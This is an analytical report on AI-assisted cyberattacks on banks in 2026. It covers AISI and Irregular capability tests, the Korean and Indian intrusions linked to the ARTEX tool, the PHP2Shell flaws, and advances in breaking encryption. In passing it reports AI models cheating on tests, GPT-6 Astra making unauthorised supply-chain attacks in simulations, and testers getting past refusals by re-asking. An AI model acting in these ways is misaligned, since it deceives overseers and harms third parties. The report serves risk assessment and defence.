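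The lag matters because all of the Zero Energy results come from models without their safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on risky cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who want wider access, according to Thesis9, so an ordinary criminal with a subscription can't just repeat the test. But users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. If the 4–7 month lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model with similar skills would appear between January and April 2027.

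### Planted flaws and old flaws

Capture-the-flag tasks guarantee that there is something to find, but a model attacking real software may waste days on code with no useful flaw. Zero Energy partly addresses this objection, and Irregular's FrontierCyber tests address it more fully because they use current, off-the-shelf software and devices with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Neither solved any in the hardest group.

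GPT-6 Astra discovered several zero-days during these tests. One, in a widely used open source database, would let an attacker who can reach the server over a network run commands on it and read its data. Another was in the part of a common browser that runs programs from websites, but Irregular had turned off a protective barrier that would normally contain the damage. A third let a phone app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. Many banks send warnings by text message, so a thief might use such a flaw to hide one.

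Another problem is that a model may have seen old flaws and their published exploits during training, which can greatly inflate its score. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw and asks for a working exploit. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on this test but only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The lower score is a better guide to how well the model could exploit a flaw that nobody has written about.

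Over two weeks, AISI staff also used several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a working copy of AISI's own research platform. They found and fixed a previously unnoticed mistake that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Because people directed the search, it is weak evidence about unaided attacks, but it shows that models can find real weaknesses in a defended system run by security specialists.

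Models also sometimes cheat on these tests, which makes the scores less reliable. The Decoder reported that in AISI's tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the models broke the rules in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs. Some of these shortcuts might work just as well in a real attack. But a shortcut that relies on a quirk of the test would be useless against a bank, so counting it as a success would overstate the model's skill.

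### Attacks with nobody watching

The strongest objection is that the simulated networks had no defenders. In The Last Ones, models were not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. Zero Energy had automatic security controls, but no team watched for intruders or tried to remove them. Thesis9 noted that the test therefore gives no information about whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network.

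Monitoring matters most when an attacker relies on retries. In the example where the model may retry each step once, it finishes all 32 steps 72% of the time. If each failed first attempt also has a 20% chance of alerting someone who shuts the intruder out, the model completes each step with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.972, and finishes all 32 steps about 40% of the time. Catching a fifth of the failed first attempts therefore stops almost half of the attacks that would have succeeded.

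Evasion is also the skill that has improved least. In Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although Astra was much better at nearly everything else. Irregular concluded that Astra could threaten real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

But real defenders are often slow. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours, while intruders in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days. A bank security team that takes days to notice an intruder may do little to stop an attack that finishes within a day. A bank whose staff respond within an hour is much better protected, but no published AISI result yet covers that case.

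Some features of the test made it harder for the models. For instance, they had no internet access, which real attackers would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had paused its riskiest tests in August after agents with internet access acted against real people. AISI describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

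### No test on a bank

None of these simulations contained a payment system or a bank's ledger. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an intruder has fewer ways in but also less to search. A large bank has thousands of connected systems, some decades old and running specialised software that few outsiders have seen.

Full control of a simulated company network is closest to the second level of harm, the theft of data, because an intruder with that control can usually copy the company's files. The same control may also be enough to shut the company down. Stealing a bank's money or corrupting its records would take further steps, each of which could fail, and the tests measured none of them. Tests on a simulated bank with a ledger, backups and staff on duty would give much better evidence about the higher levels.

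### Developers who test their own products

Developers have reasons to exaggerate how capable their models are and how safely they behave. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra the company's highest cybersecurity risk rating, "Critical". This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The rating could frighten customers, but it also makes the product look powerful.

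Outside evidence broadly supports the developers' claims about capability. AISI, which has no commercial interest in the models, said its Zero Energy results were consistent with the "Critical" rating. Irregular's evaluation is somewhat less independent because the company worked with OpenAI on it. AISI has so far tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so there is no direct comparison with Anthropic's or Google's.

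Tests have given less support to the developers' claims about good behaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in its own simulations, AISI found that Astra made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (code that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI's finding is more worrying for banks that give such a model access to their systems, because these attacks can happen without a hostile user.

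Criminals' AI-assisted attacks have so far been less inventive than the models' attacks in these tests. On November 24, a week before AISI published its Zero Energy results, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but the attackers exploited only known weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

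## AI-assisted attacks on banks in South Korea and India

In the autumn of 2026, attackers broke into financial firms in South Korea and India, apparently with the help of AI. They took customers' personal data in South Korea and money in India. The targets were real firms with customers and staff, unlike the simulated networks in AISI's tests. The victims and the police hold most of the facts and have published only some.

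### Data thefts at Korean firms

The Korean attacks came to light on September 30, according to Smalley's *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (2026). The next day Shinhan Bank, one of the country's largest, reported that intruders had obtained data on about 25,000 customers. On October 2, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank reported leaks affecting 119 and 89 customers, respectively. By October 5, seven firms had reported leaks covering more than 67,000 people, according to Park's *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). The stolen data included names, contact details, national identity numbers, incomes and loan limits.

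The intruders repeatedly probed less protected systems that employees, outside contractors and loan agents use, rather than the core systems where banks keep their ledgers. 최's *금융권 AI 해킹 확산 우려…국힘 "李정부 대응은 아날로그* (2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24, describes the route at each bank. At Shinhan, the intruders reached a service for quick loan enquiries without passing the normal identity check. At KB Kookmin they entered a mobile system that staff use for work, and at Hana a system that supports sales staff. KB Kookmin and Hana said that nobody had breached the networks their customers use for online banking. Woori and NH NongHyup, the other two of the five largest banks, noticed similar attempts but found no leaks.

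The count more than doubled within ten days. On October 14 the Financial Services Commission (FSC), a Korean regulator, put it at 16 firms and about 100,000 exposed records, according to Park's *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026). The firms were four banks, four savings banks, two other lenders, two online investment firms, two cryptocurrency businesses, a payment provider and a federation of credit cooperatives.

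Regulators had found no evidence that the intruders took account or card numbers. The FSC's chairman had said there was no sign of leaked data that thieves could use directly to make payments. On October 19, Hana's chief executive told parliament that the bank had confirmed no customer losses, according to Lee's *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks* (2026). These statements are provisional, because firms were still searching their systems for signs of intrusion when the FSC published its count.

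Thieves can still profit from the leaked data. Hwang Sung-ho of Nord Security, which sells security software, told Park that a phone number has limited value on its own, but that a criminal who also knows the owner's income and loan limit can build a very convincing scam. Losses from such scams could appear months later, and each would be hard to trace to the October leaks.

The attacks were small by the standards of Korean data breaches. Lee's *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) compares them with breaches that affected 33 million users of the online retailer Coupang in 2025 and nearly 40 million users of the streaming service Tving in June 2026. The number of people affected by the Tving breach alone was about 400 times the number of records the FSC counted. Korean officials were alarmed instead by how many financial firms intruders entered within a few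 days.

### ARTEX and the search for the attacker

Investigators found traces of a program called ARTEX on a server that the attackers appear to have used. ARTEX automates penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break into an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses. It uses an AI model for much of this work. The model looks for weak points, adjusts its approach to what it finds and moves on to the next target. ARTEX is an open source tool in Chinese. It was meant for testers, but anyone could download it, so attackers could use it just as easily.

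CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), which the US security firm published on October 7, gives the most detailed account of the attacker. According to Lee's *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026), CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money, possibly acting alone. CrowdStrike based this on the attacker's choice of ARTEX and on Chinese-language instructions it had observed.

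According to CrowdStrike, ARTEX ran mainly on V4.1-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the attacker used Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, in separate sessions of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. All three models were commercially available, and slightly older models from DeepSeek and Zhipu had trailed the leading American models in AISI's tests. If CrowdStrike is right, restricting access to the most capable models would not have prevented these attacks.

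The evidence about the attacker's identity is much weaker. In one session, the attacker asked for help writing a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong, a province in southern China, but had first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19. The CV could describe the attacker or someone else, or it could be false. Stanciuc's *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (2026) notes that CrowdStrike could not confirm a link between the CV and the attacker.

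Korean police formally opened an investigation on October 6 and soon enlarged the team from 28 people to 43, according to Jhoo's *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists* (2026). By October 8 they had found 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks, but the attacker had used most of them as cover. Police were considering whether the attacker was one person or an organised group. A week later, the FSC was still investigating whether the same hackers had attacked all 16 firms. When the bank chiefs appeared before parliament on October 19, the authorities were still trying to identify the perpetrators.

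Investigators may never identify the attackers. South Korean financial firms had reported 18 suspected overseas attacks since 2024, and investigators had identified those responsible for only two, according to The Korea Herald's *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026).

Later findings made traces of ARTEX weak evidence of who carried out an attack, or even of the motive. At the end of October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a separate group that was using the tool to spy on valuable targets. In November, Indian authorities connected ARTEX with thefts from lenders. Its developer stopped publishing new versions in October because "some bad actors" had abused it, but anyone who had already downloaded a copy could keep using it.

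### The fall in Korean deposits

Customers withdrew a lot of money from Korean banks in the days after the first reports. Demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, fell at the five largest banks from 675.5 trillion won on September 30 to 655.4 trillion on October 11, according to Park's *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (2026). That is a fall of 20.1 trillion won (about $15 billion), or 3%. Time deposits, which customers commit for a fixed period, fell by another 2.7 trillion won after growing for five months. Together, the two kinds of deposit shrank by about 1.4%.

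The timing fits a loss of trust in the banks, which is how a cyber run would begin. Korean newspapers disagreed about the cause. The headline of 이데일리's *해킹 사태에 자금 썰물…단기 금리 올려 '집토끼' 잡는 은행들* (2026) linked the outflow to the hacking, while 예's *'해킹 여파?' 요구불예금 20조 빠졌다..은행 조달 부담 우려* (2026) presented the link as a question and focused mainly on concerns about the banks' funding costs.

A larger fall earlier in the year came from customers moving money to accounts that paid more interest, not from hacking. In July, the same five banks lost 56.4 trillion won of demand deposits, or 7.8%, the largest monthly fall in more than six years, according to 임's *금리상승기 예금으로 몰리는 뭉칫돈…5대은행, 한달새 42조↑* (2026). The central bank had raised its interest rate from 2.5% to 2.75% in the middle of that month. Demand deposits fell by an average of about 1.8 trillion won a day in July, the same pace as in the 11 days of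 October.

October's starting point also makes the fall look larger. Demand deposits rose by about 11 trillion won, from 664.1 trillion on August 6, to reach their September 30 level, and more than half of the October fall only reversed that rise. September 30 was also the last day of a quarter, when companies' balances can be unusually high or low because they settle bills, wages and debts around then.

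Park does not give figures for the same 11 days of earlier years, and holidays would distort a comparison with them. People travel and spend heavily around Chuseok, the Korean harvest festival, which fell on September 25 in 2026 but on October 6 in 2025. A fairer test would use several years and adjust for both the festival and the end of the quarter.

In October, unlike in July, demand and time deposits both fell, which means that customers spent the money or moved it elsewhere. Between the end of June and August 6, time deposits at the five banks grew by 42 trillion won, so most of the money that left demand deposits could have stayed at the same banks.

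Some of the money leaving banks may have gone into the stock market. 임's *"은행 기업예금 17.6% 급증…자금 유출 위험 대비해야"* (2026) reports a Korea Institute of Finance analysis which found that households' deposits at Korean banks fell by 3.5% in the year to August as people bought shares. Companies' deposits grew by 17.6% over the same period, to 813 trillion won, or more than a third of the total, so a few large companies can change the figures substantially. 서 and 박's *믿었던 기업마저 돈 뺀다” 차곡차곡 늘던 ‘기업정기예금’ 10월 들어 꺾여, 은행권 비상* (2026) reports that companies' time deposits began to fall in October, after growing by nearly 60 trillion won during the year. Fear of hackers could still be a cause, since Duffie and Younger expected large business customers to be the ones who would run.

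Figures for each bank would be far more informative than the total for all five. If frightened customers had moved 10 trillion won from Shinhan to Woori, which reported no leak, the total would not have changed. The published total could therefore conceal a run on one bank, and ordinary movements of money could make it look as if there had been a run on all five.

Still, calling the October fall a run would go well beyond the evidence. At the same pace, the banks would have lost about 8% of their demand deposits in 30 days, while even the mildest run in Duffie and Younger's study took 24% of wholesale deposits in that time. The banks responded much as they would to any shortage of cheap funding, by raising rates on three-month deposits above 3% and advertising special offers of up to 4%. In mid-November, 이데일리's *예금 1000조 쌓였는데도 불안하다…‘큰손’ 기업에 떠는 은행들* (2026) described banks that had accumulated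 1,000 trillion won in deposits and feared that large companies would leave for better rates. Worries about hacking may have added to the October outflow, but that effect cannot be separated from the others with these figures.

### Thefts from Indian lenders

In India, the attackers stole money. Two government bodies, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) and the home ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), issued the main warnings. CERT-In first warned in October that criminals were misusing the connections that let one firm's software instruct another's to pay out money.

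On November 4 the two bodies reported "multi-crore unauthorised transactions" in individual cases, according to Ranjan's *MHA's I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud* (2026). A crore is 10 million rupees, so each of these thefts came to at least 20 million rupees, or roughly $200,000. The attackers targeted banks, other lenders and financial technology firms. They got in through unpatched software and badly configured servers, then moved on to the systems that pay out money automatically. They passed the proceeds through other people's bank accounts and deleted transaction records, which made the money harder to trace.

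A day later, CERT-In reported that a campaign it called Crafty Falcon had escalated significantly. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) says that intruders were still getting into financial firms, including some that had taken corrective measures after the earlier warnings. In several cases, the attackers returned to firms that had not fully fixed their weaknesses. The attackers relied on publicly available AI tools that could carry out much of an attack with little human help. ARTEX was one of these tools, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

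In mid-November CERT-In described a different kind of theft, in which attackers altered business records or changed who could approve what, then let the firm's ordinary payment process send the money. The victims included financial firms and suppliers of technology for government-linked payments. CERT-In did not attribute these thefts to any group, so it is unclear whether they were part of the Crafty Falcon campaign.

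A theft can pass a working check if an intruder has altered the record the check relies on. The remedy is to have someone who does not rely on the same system separately check changes to the records. CERT-In found that the attackers had exploited gaps in this kind of independent verification.

CERT-In also said that AI agents had cut the time between entry and final impact "from days to a few hours". That is plausible, since the fastest model in AISI's Zero Energy test took over a company network in just over five hours. But The Hacker News quotes the claim without saying how many cases it rests on or how long comparable thefts took before, so outsiders cannot check it. CERT-In also observed that attackers increasingly struck at weekends and on holidays. Faster attacks would make this more worrying, because a four-hour attack that begins on a Saturday morning is over well before staff return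 on Monday, when a three-day attack would still be under way.

CERT-In's mid-November warning about the Indian thefts did not reveal how much money the attackers had taken or who they were. None of the warnings, as reported, identifies the firms that lost money or gives the amounts they recovered. IANS lists State Bank of India, AU Small Finance Bank and the lender Spandana Sphoorty among the firms targeted in October, but does not say whether any of them lost money. The official warnings would be consistent with total thefts of 200 million rupees (ten thefts of 20 million each) or 20 billion rupees (a hundred thefts of 200 million each).

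### Where the attacks stand on the scale of harm

The Korean attacks reached the second level of harm, the theft of data, and could lead to more harm at the first level, fraud on individual customers. The Indian attacks reached the third level, the theft of money from institutions. Officials have not reported a long outage from either campaign. In July 2025, a ransomware group's attack disrupted Seoul Guarantee Insurance, a Korean financial firm, for 64 hours, but The Korea Herald's account does not mention AI.

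The Korean attacks did not reach the fifth level of harm, which requires simultaneous failure or corrupted records at many institutions. There were sixteen victims in two weeks, but the firms kept working. In India, attackers tampered with records at more than one firm. The published warnings describe these as records of approvals, business relationships and past transactions, and do not describe any bank losing track of how much each customer had.

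The Korean case comes close to one of the nine early signs, a single campaign in which attackers use AI to enter ten banks by separate routes. The FSC's list includes eight banks and savings banks, and the intruders used a different kind of system at each of the three largest. The case falls short because investigators have not established that the same people attacked all of them. A few more victims would not have settled the main doubt about the argument from shared software, because the intruders do not seem to have reached any ledger.

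Another sign is theft by people with no hacking background. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said after the attacks that AI now lets people hack easily "even without specialized skills". The Korean case does not establish this. If the CV is accurate, the attacker was a security researcher, and if it is false, nobody outside the investigation knows how skilled the attacker was.

### How much AI added

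Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, told Lee that AI was very likely involved because human hackers would need weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. Lim compared the speed difference to a person running versus a Ferrari.

Other observers put more weight on the victims' own failings. Pape's *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites* (2026) described the apparent failures as lapses in "ordinary cyber hygiene" that US regulators repeatedly point out. The intruders also seem to have tried usernames and passwords stolen from other services, an old technique.

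Official inspections support this view. The FSC found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms it reviewed by October 8, or 23%. Common problems included missing patches, systems their manufacturers no longer supported and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. Authorised testers found over 20% more flaws at Korean banks in 2025 than the year before, while security spending fell at the three large banks with comparable figures, according to 예's *은행 '보안 구멍' 20% 늘었는데 정보보호 투자는 되레 줄어* (2026). 서 and 박's *'AI 해킹, 발등의 불인데' 은행 매년 취약점 1000건 발생..일부 3년째 '방치'* (2026) reported that some known flaws had gone unfixed into a third year.

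Testers may find more flaws because they search harder, and the FSC's totals do not show whether the 16 victims were among the 130 deficient firms. Even if all 16 were, the other 114 deficient firms had reported no leak. Woori's chief executive told parliament that the bank faced about 200 hacking attempts a day and felt lucky to have escaped harm.

Old weaknesses alone also cannot explain the timing, since many had existed for years before intruders got into 16 firms within about two weeks. Lim's inference from speed is also incomplete, because hackers have long used ordinary programs to search many systems automatically. The models and instructions that CrowdStrike observed are stronger evidence that AI took part, though they do not show how much AI sped up the attacker.

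The two explanations are compatible because their effects multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker can examine 5 firms in two weeks by hand or 100 with AI, and that 20% of firms have a weakness that is easy to exploit. The attacker gets into one firm by hand and 20 with AI. If the firms had fixed nine-tenths of those weaknesses beforehand, the attacker with AI would have got into only two. So 19 of the 20 break-ins would not have happened without AI, and better maintenance would have prevented 18.

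The published evidence from both countries fits this pattern better than it fits either explanation alone, though real attacks are less tidy. The accounts describe missing patches, weak identity checks and poorly supervised approvals, not flaws that only a very advanced AI could find. The British attacks that the NCSC reported in November fit the pattern too. Basic maintenance should therefore prevent much of this harm, though India's repeat intrusions suggest that partial repairs are not enough when AI makes a second attempt easy.

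Hwang Suk-jin, a security specialist at Dongguk University, attributed the limited damage in Korea to the attackers entering supporting networks instead of the banks' core ones. He also warned that the attacks might have been a trial for something larger. Korean banks have since promised to spend more on security. KB Kookmin plans to raise its security budget from 86.1 billion won to more than 100 billion in 2027. The FSC is also considering loosening the network separation rules, which require financial firms to keep internal systems apart from the internet, so that firms can use outside AI services to look for flaws. That could speed up repairs, but it would also create new connections to the systems that the October intruders apparently never reached.

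## Incidents in shared software, encryption and AI agents

The intruders in South Korea and India got in through weaknesses at individual firms. Other events in 2026 involved technology that banks share with almost every online service: a programming language behind most websites, the mathematics that protects connections, and AI agents that work unsupervised.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is an open source language for programs that run on web servers, the computers that send out web pages. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), either flaw could, under certain conditions, let an outsider run commands on a server without a password. An intruder who can do this can usually read the server's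 data, change its pages or try to reach connected machines.

The flaws were in the parts of PHP that manage memory and handle errors. For example, if a visitor's request reached its memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could keep half-finished data and later treat it as valid. Nearly every request passes through this code, so programmers struggled to repair it without breaking the many programs that depend on it.

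In 2024, two years before the fix, a PHP developer saw the first signs of the memory problem while repairing a fault that an outside audit had found. Nobody could show how an attacker would use the problem, and the PHP security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on a repair. The Foundation now calls the delay "a structural failure".

Researchers using AI showed how dangerous the problem was. The security firm Calif began an audit on July 30, 2026, and on August 11 reported a way to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security firm Wiz did so on August 24. The Foundation had scanned PHP with Anthropic's Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits these three reports with making the full impact clear.

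The maintainers kept the details private for ten weeks while they wrote patches and passed them to the largest web hosts. On October 20, two days before the planned release, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online, so the maintainers brought the release forward by a day. Many people feared that attackers with AI would build exploits faster than website owners could update. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, the security journalist Whittaker (2026) admitted having expected a wave of mass hacks.

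Eadicicco and Ziady (2026) reported in *Websites shut down globally after AI finds flaw* that the flaws could affect 70% of the world's websites. According to 阿利恩 Alion (2026), in *PHP2Shell漏洞風暴 BBC多個節目網頁暫時下線*, Wiz had made a similar estimate, which the BBC could not confirm. About 70% of websites use PHP, but an attacker could not necessarily break into all of them. Researchers had demonstrated a full takeover with default settings on one common type of server. On another type, the attack also needed a suitable program running on the site.

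Security agencies in several countries advised organisations that could not patch immediately to consider going offline. The Wikimedia Foundation shut down some systems as a precaution, and some readers briefly could not open parts of Wikipedia (阿利恩 Alion, 2026, *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*). The British government took a similar step, and a minister told the House of Lords that it was meant to protect data (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*). Most of the disruption the public saw that week came from these precautions.

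### What attackers did with the flaws

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers were already trying to use the flaws on October 17, four days before the patches, and that mass activity began soon after the release. Four days is not unusual, since Mandiant's average head start for 2025 was about a week. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by October 26 one laboratory's monitoring systems, which include decoy servers, had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 internet addresses in 70 countries.

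Few of these attempts are known to have worked. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful takeovers, but these were of a decoy set up to be easy to exploit. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, withdrew its claim that an attack on a European government agency was related to the flaws. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported that three days later the security firm GreyNoise had counted at least six successful exploitations.

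The most serious published allegation came from another security company, Dream, which described a suspected Chinese campaign against servers affiliated with the US government. Jones (2026) reports in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* that the campaign used AI and hit two dozen targets. Firewalls filter traffic between networks. Dream found that the attacker used PHP2Shell to run commands on the firewalls and then needed a second flaw, in the Linux operating system, to control them fully.

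This case matters for banks because they use firewalls to separate their public websites from their ledgers. If many banks used the same flawed firewall, an intruder would not need to find a completely new way through each one, which is the least supported step in the argument about shared software. In this case, though, the attacker had to tailor the exploit to one firewall product and its different versions, and there were only about two dozen known victims. Neither Greig nor Jones described an intruder reaching a bank's ledger.

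The October patches also did not close the route permanently. On November 19, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported new fixes, one of which completed an October repair. Four days later, another flaw reopened the October route, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026). Website owners who had updated promptly in October had to update again. One argument for defenders, that a patch permanently removes an opportunity for attackers, therefore holds only for complete patches.

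### Why the PHP flaws did less harm than people feared

Whittaker credited the quiet preparation, which got patches to the biggest hosts before most attackers knew what to look for. For example, WordPress.com, which hosts many sites, told customers on the day of the release that their sites were already safe (Stewart, 2026, *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*). Whittaker also thought defenders had been lucky, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

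The security firm Trail of Bits built a working exploit for the flaws but did not release it. Its chief executive called it "production-grade", meaning that it worked on servers with ordinary settings and under normal load. If a criminal group had built the same exploit in August, when no patch existed, the large hosts would have been as exposed as everyone else.

That could easily have happened. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported the problem within 13 days of each other, which suggests that anyone with similar tools had a fair chance of finding it. Attacks did begin before the public release. Whittaker attributes them to a few highly skilled attackers who either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. By then, the defenders had been working on a repair for 67 days.

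On December 3, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether "Black October" had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The lack of mass attacks does not settle this, because people had to decide before they knew the outcome. Suppose closing a website for a day costs £20,000 and a break-in would cost £2 million. Closing is worth it if it lowers the chance of a break-in that day by more than one percentage point. It may therefore have been sensible for an organisation that could not patch quickly, even though an attack was unlikely, but it would have been pointless for WordPress.com.

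October's result is also only one trial. If defenders had a 90% chance of containing each flaw of this kind, they would probably contain the first, but they would have only about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of containing ten in a row. Much depends on whether the people who repair shared software can keep up. Between July and October, the PHP security team worked through more than 100 reports that proved to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helped sort them, but people made every decision and worked on every patch.

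Security firms were watching closely for mass attacks, so the lack of reports is fairly good evidence that none took place in October, but weaker evidence that nobody got in quietly. An intruder who entered a server before its owner installed the patch could still be there, because the patch doesn't remove anyone already inside.

### What encryption protects in a bank connection

When Ana opens Northbank's app, her phone and the bank's computer first agree on a secret key for that session. The bank also proves its identity with a digital signature, which the phone checks against the bank's certificate. The phone and the bank's computer then use the session key to scramble everything they send each other. Key agreement and signatures use different mathematics from the scrambling, so a discovery that weakens one may leave the others secure.

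| What an attacker can break | What this makes possible | What it does not make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Key agreement | Reading Ana's session, even from a recording made years earlier | Changing a payment on its way, unless the break takes only moments |
| The bank's signature | Posing as Northbank, if the attacker can also divert Ana's traffic | Reading sessions recorded earlier |
| The signature on a phone update | Passing off a harmful program as the maker's own | Getting the program onto phones without also controlling how updates reach them |

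The table applies to up-to-date connections, which make a fresh key for each session. Some older systems use one long-lasting RSA key to protect every session key. Breaking that key would expose all the traffic an eavesdropper had recorded.

### Factoring an 896-bit number

In September 2026, the public record for factoring the kind of large number that RSA encryption relies on fell twice in 16 days. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the record had stood at 829 bits, or 250 digits, since 2020. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits on September 3, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits, or 270 digits, on September 19. Both used AI coding agents, which adapted existing open source programs to run on graphics chips and used otherwise idle machines.

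The agents' contribution was mainly engineering, and the difficulty of factoring still rises steeply with the length of the number. For the best published method on ordinary computers, the work needed to factor a number N is very roughly proportional to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where ln is the natural logarithm. By this formula, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number about 35 billion times as much. If the 896-bit calculation had cost $100,000 (an invented figure), the same method would cost about $3 million for 1,024 bits and $3.5 quadrillion for 2,048 bits. Weis warned that many organisations with data centres full of graphics chips could now break 1,024-bit keys.

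This does not let a thief pose as Northbank to Ana's phone. The authorities that issue certificates for public websites stopped accepting 1,024-bit RSA keys more than a decade ago and now require at least 2,048 bits. Some old equipment and some systems for signing email still use shorter keys. A thief who broke an email key could send Ana a message that appeared to be signed by the bank, which would help with fraud at the first level of harm.

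Lu and Weis worked on challenge numbers that protect nothing, and the results were public at once, so owners of old keys were warned before anyone had reported a theft using this method. The episode supports the claim that AI makes known attacks cheaper, but it is very weak evidence that anyone is about to break the keys that banks use. Closing a 35-billion-fold gap would require a better method or a different kind of computer, and these records required neither.

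### Anthropic's lattice results

A large quantum computer could run a method, published in 1994, that breaks RSA and the other main system for key agreement and signatures. Banks and technology companies are therefore moving to replacements based on lattices, which are regular grids of points. These replacements rely on the difficulty of, roughly, finding the grid point nearest to a given position when the grid has hundreds of dimensions. The two main US standards of this kind are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures.

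On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on work by an unreleased Claude model. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) notes that only one describes an attack, while the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. A proof-checking program confirmed the proofs.

The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra structure, which designers use to keep keys short. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which falls between polynomial and exponential. For a problem of size n = 1,024, a polynomial method that takes n³ steps needs about a billion, a quasi-polynomial method that takes n^(log₂ n) steps needs about 10^30, and an exponential method that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^308. These figures only compare rates of growth and don't show how many steps it would take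 to break a real key. Still, moving from exponential to quasi-polynomial time is a large theoretical advance, and cryptographers have good reason to take it seriously.

A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep moving to the new systems. The US standards agency NIST reached a similar view on December 3 in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) and remained confident in its standards.

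Nothing changes for Ana's connection at present, because an ordinary computer cannot run the algorithm and someone with a large quantum computer would do better to attack the older encryption. If a later version of the attack did break ML-KEM, the replacement for that encryption, anyone with that version and a large quantum computer could read sessions that ML-KEM had protected. Many browsers already combine ML-KEM with an older method, so an attacker has to break both. This protects against a flaw in ML-KEM that ordinary computers can exploit, but not against a quantum computer that can break both methods.

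Researchers found this weakness while banks were still making the change, when fixing it takes much less work than it would afterwards. Designers can lengthen keys or choose lattices with less structure. The three supporting papers also give evidence about which designs to trust.

### Unpublished weaknesses in encryption now in use

The findings most relevant to today's bank connections have not been made public. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency distinguished Anthropic's lattice papers from other, unpublished discoveries about cryptography already in use. That week, US officials urged a faster move to the new systems, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

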